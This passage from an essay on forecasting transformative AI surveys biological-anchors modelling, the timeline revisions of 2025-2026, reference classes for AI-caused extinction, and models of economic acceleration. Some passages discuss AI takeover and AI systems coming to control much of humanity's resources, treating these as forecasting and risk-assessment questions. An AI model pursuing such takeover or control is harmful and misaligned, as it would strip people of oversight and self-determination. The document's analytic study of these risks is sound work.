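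The model also doesn't account for how close researchers seem to be, or for anything AI systems learned to do after 2020. Calculated from the end of 2026, the 4 percent version would give 10/379, or 2.6 percent, by 2036, mainly because fewer years remain. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to update. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used it that way in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He argued that a prior of 8 percent by 2036 is high enough that detailed evidence needn't overcome an enormous burden of proof, and put his own estimate above 10 percent.

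### How biological anchors went wrong

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made a forecast that used more information about AI. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then how soon developers could afford it. In simplified form,

years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ computation used now) / log(yearly growth factor)

The growth factor applies to effective compute, which counts both extra computation and more efficient algorithms. Cotra estimated the computation needed for transformative AI by averaging several "biological anchors". Some started from the human brain, while another counted all the calculations done by animal brains over evolutionary history. Her central forecast was the 2050s.

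A 2026 review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that the strange anchors caused little of the forecast's error, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and that the error came mostly from the growth factor. Cotra's figures implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, but it actually grew 10.7 times a year. If transformative AI needed a trillion times more effective compute than AI had in 2020, getting there would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Overestimating the compute needed by a factor of ten would add only about two years at the slower rate.

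Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30 percent a year but which improved by about 200 percent. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models that measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, or a 68 percent improvement a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative system than on a narrow benchmark.

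Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. The six models came from one task, so a leave-one-out test on them would not have revealed this difference. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Her model gave transformative AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the median date forecast at the time of the review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges that reflected their uncertainty.

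With the corrected growth rates, a later version of the model by Davidson gives a date of about 2030 for AGI. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the approach's favour because it matches what many forecasters now expect. But this agreement doesn't yet test the approach, because those forecasters saw the same rapid growth and AGI hasn't arrived.

### How timelines moved in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts made in other ways also moved earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that by early 2026 prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for full automation of labour moved from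 2164 to 2116. Rewording a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the dates. Sarma and colleagues also point out that no forecasts of AGI have resolved yet, so the field can't use them to check anyone's calibration.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how fast such estimates can change. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

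Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) moved their forecast dates slightly earlier again and changed their method. They had been extrapolating the length of coding task that AI can complete, but nobody could say what length would amount to full automation, so they now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before,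 and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. This implies that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. That is a reason not to treat the new dates as much more certain than the old ones. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028, but the methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of its tests, and that the published study omits key evidence needed to rule out growth in computing power as the cause.

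These forecasts hardly use past technologies. They extrapolate from AI's own record, much as the successful earnings forecasts matched companies on past earnings. That record can show a change that no reference class of inventions would. But no AI has yet replaced a company's whole research staff, so the forecasts go beyond the data at the point that matters most. Other forecasters also revised their views in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain.

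### Reference classes for extinction

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for past cases that could give a starting probability of human extinction from AI that surpasses humans. The table gives results from five kinds of evidence, all for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly intelligent one | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
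| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Near 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Different ways of combining the classes give probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of humanity's resources AI would come to control, using cases such as governments, companies and humans' use of land. Those estimates range from 5 to 60 percent, which suggests that large transfers of control are much more likely than extinction.

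The figure for inventions shows how little information some of these classes contain. No invention has ever caused human extinction, and if one had, nobody would be here to count it. The estimate therefore comes from a statistical prior that adds half a success and half a failure to the record. After n harmless inventions, it gives

0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting seven inventions gives an estimate of about 6 percent, and counting 81 gives 0.6 percent, close to the two ends of the range in the table. Since none of the inventions caused extinction, the estimate depends on how many the forecaster considers threatening and on the choice of prior.

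Outcomes in the species class vary, because humans wiped out some species and spared others. Its mechanism is also closer to the one that worries people about AI, in which a more capable agent takes resources that others need. But animals didn't design humans or choose how to train them, and humans may be as unusual among intelligent species as AI is among inventions. The estimate also depends on the averaging method. Freitas-Groff's weighted arithmetic mean for this class is 6.7 percent, while the weighted geometric mean, which gives high values less influence, is 0.5 percent.

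The estimates span a factor of more than 1,000, too wide a range for a precise forecast. But most of the classes don't support a better-than-even chance of extinction, and several give a risk far too high to ignore. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and recommends adjusting the results in light of other evidence.

### Treating economic eras as past cases

Some forecasters use whole eras of economic history instead of single technologies. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, fits two million years of estimated world output with three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Another hundredfold speed-up would cut the doubling time of an economy growing at 3 percent a year from about 23 years to about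 12 weeks.

Hanson extrapolates the ratio between the growth rates of successive eras rather than the absolute increase, so his forecast can go far beyond any past growth rate. But three eras provide only two speed-ups, and Hanson said these only weakly suggest that another might come within a century. The oldest figures for world output are little more than guesses based on population. The pattern doesn't show what would cause a fourth era, so AI is a candidate only because forecasters have other reasons to think it could speed up growth that much.

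David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) treats history as one continuous acceleration, with random shocks. Leaving out the shocks, the core of such a model is

growth rate = a × (world output)^b

If b is positive, a larger economy grows faster, which makes it even larger. Under the formula, output becomes infinite after 1/(b × current growth rate) years. With growth of 3 percent and b = 0.5, that takes about 67 years. Nobody expects infinite output, but the formula implies that growth will become extremely fast before some limit slows it. Karnofsky reports that Roodman's projection gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, and treats it as a reason to keep an open mind rather than his main forecast.

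Recent history fits this model badly. If b is 0.5, the growth rate should double each time output quadruples. World output has more than quadrupled since 1960, but the growth rate hasn't risen. One explanation is that for most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it if companies can turn output directly into more artificial researchers. The forecast then depends on whether AI can replace researchers, and the long curve contains no evidence about that.

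Extrapolating from curves like this has misled people before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal production in the early 1900s. He predicted that technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### The dispute over AI's reference class

People who defend base rates cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding, noted by Freitas-Groff, that the best forecasters typically start from the frequency of similar events and then adjust. People are also poor at judging very small probabilities without a comparison. On this view, forecasters should consult several imperfect precedents for AI because no perfect one exists.

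In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They argue that its effects will be large but will take decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to build useful products, and people and institutions have to change how they work. The thirty-year wait for gains from electric factories fits this pattern. Adoption is likely to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

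Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objects that people often cite the outside view to end an argument. People came to trust the method because it worked on tasks such as estimating when someone will finish an assignment, where the new case closely resembles the old ones, but that doesn't show it works for something new in kind. If one person compares AI with earlier inventions and another compares it with the arrival of humans, each can declare the other's reasoning invalid, and neither learns anything. Freitas-Groff replies that people should use reference classes to start the discussion rather than finish it.

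In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo objects that "outside view" now covers many different things, including loose analogies, trend lines, deference to experts and suspicion of strange conclusions. Research on forecasting supports some of these much better than others. Kahneman and Tversky did not recommend dismissing fast AI progress because it sounds like science fiction, or comparing AI with electricity without saying why. Kokotajlo's criticism is fair for much of the debate, but it doesn't apply to a forecaster who lists the cases and shows how they produced the answer.

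Critics on both sides also complain of "reference class tennis", in which each debater answers the other's reference class with a more convenient one. The worry is justified, since the classes above can support forecasts of either a modest boost to productivity or an economy that doubles in weeks. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. For instance, the more weight someone puts on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be about AI.

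Saying exactly why a past case is relevant makes it harder to choose cases to fit a conclusion. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, complain that comparisons of AI with electricity or the printing press rarely identify which property they rely on. They distinguish consequences that follow from how a technology works from those that depended on circumstances. Printing made identical copies possible anywhere, but it split the Catholic Church only with the help of translators and sympathetic princes. A forecaster can expect the first kind of consequence from AI if AI works the same way, but the second kind only if the circumstances are also similar.

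Some uses of an analogy do not need a close match. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that many used the comparison to suggest policies or to show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Differences between the cases can be useful for that purpose, but they are a problem for someone who wants to carry over a growth rate or a probability.

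Fisher and Severini argue that the two camps disagree less about AI itself than about how technology changes over long periods. That is partly right, but the camps also disagree about some facts that people can check. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison depends on people and institutions continuing to set the pace. METR's finding suggests that AI is already making the pace less dependent on them inside one company, on work where researchers can test results quickly by computer. The finding is much weaker evidence about hospitals, building sites or courts.

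A forecaster can therefore use different reference classes for different questions. Electricity is a reasonable guide to how long a hospital will take to reorganise around a new tool, and AI's recent record is a better guide to the speed of AI research. The hardest forecasts, such as economic growth in the 2030s, depend on how much rapid AI research can shorten the time adoption takes. Forecasters can't settle that from the history of electricity or computers, because people had to do the reorganising in both cases.
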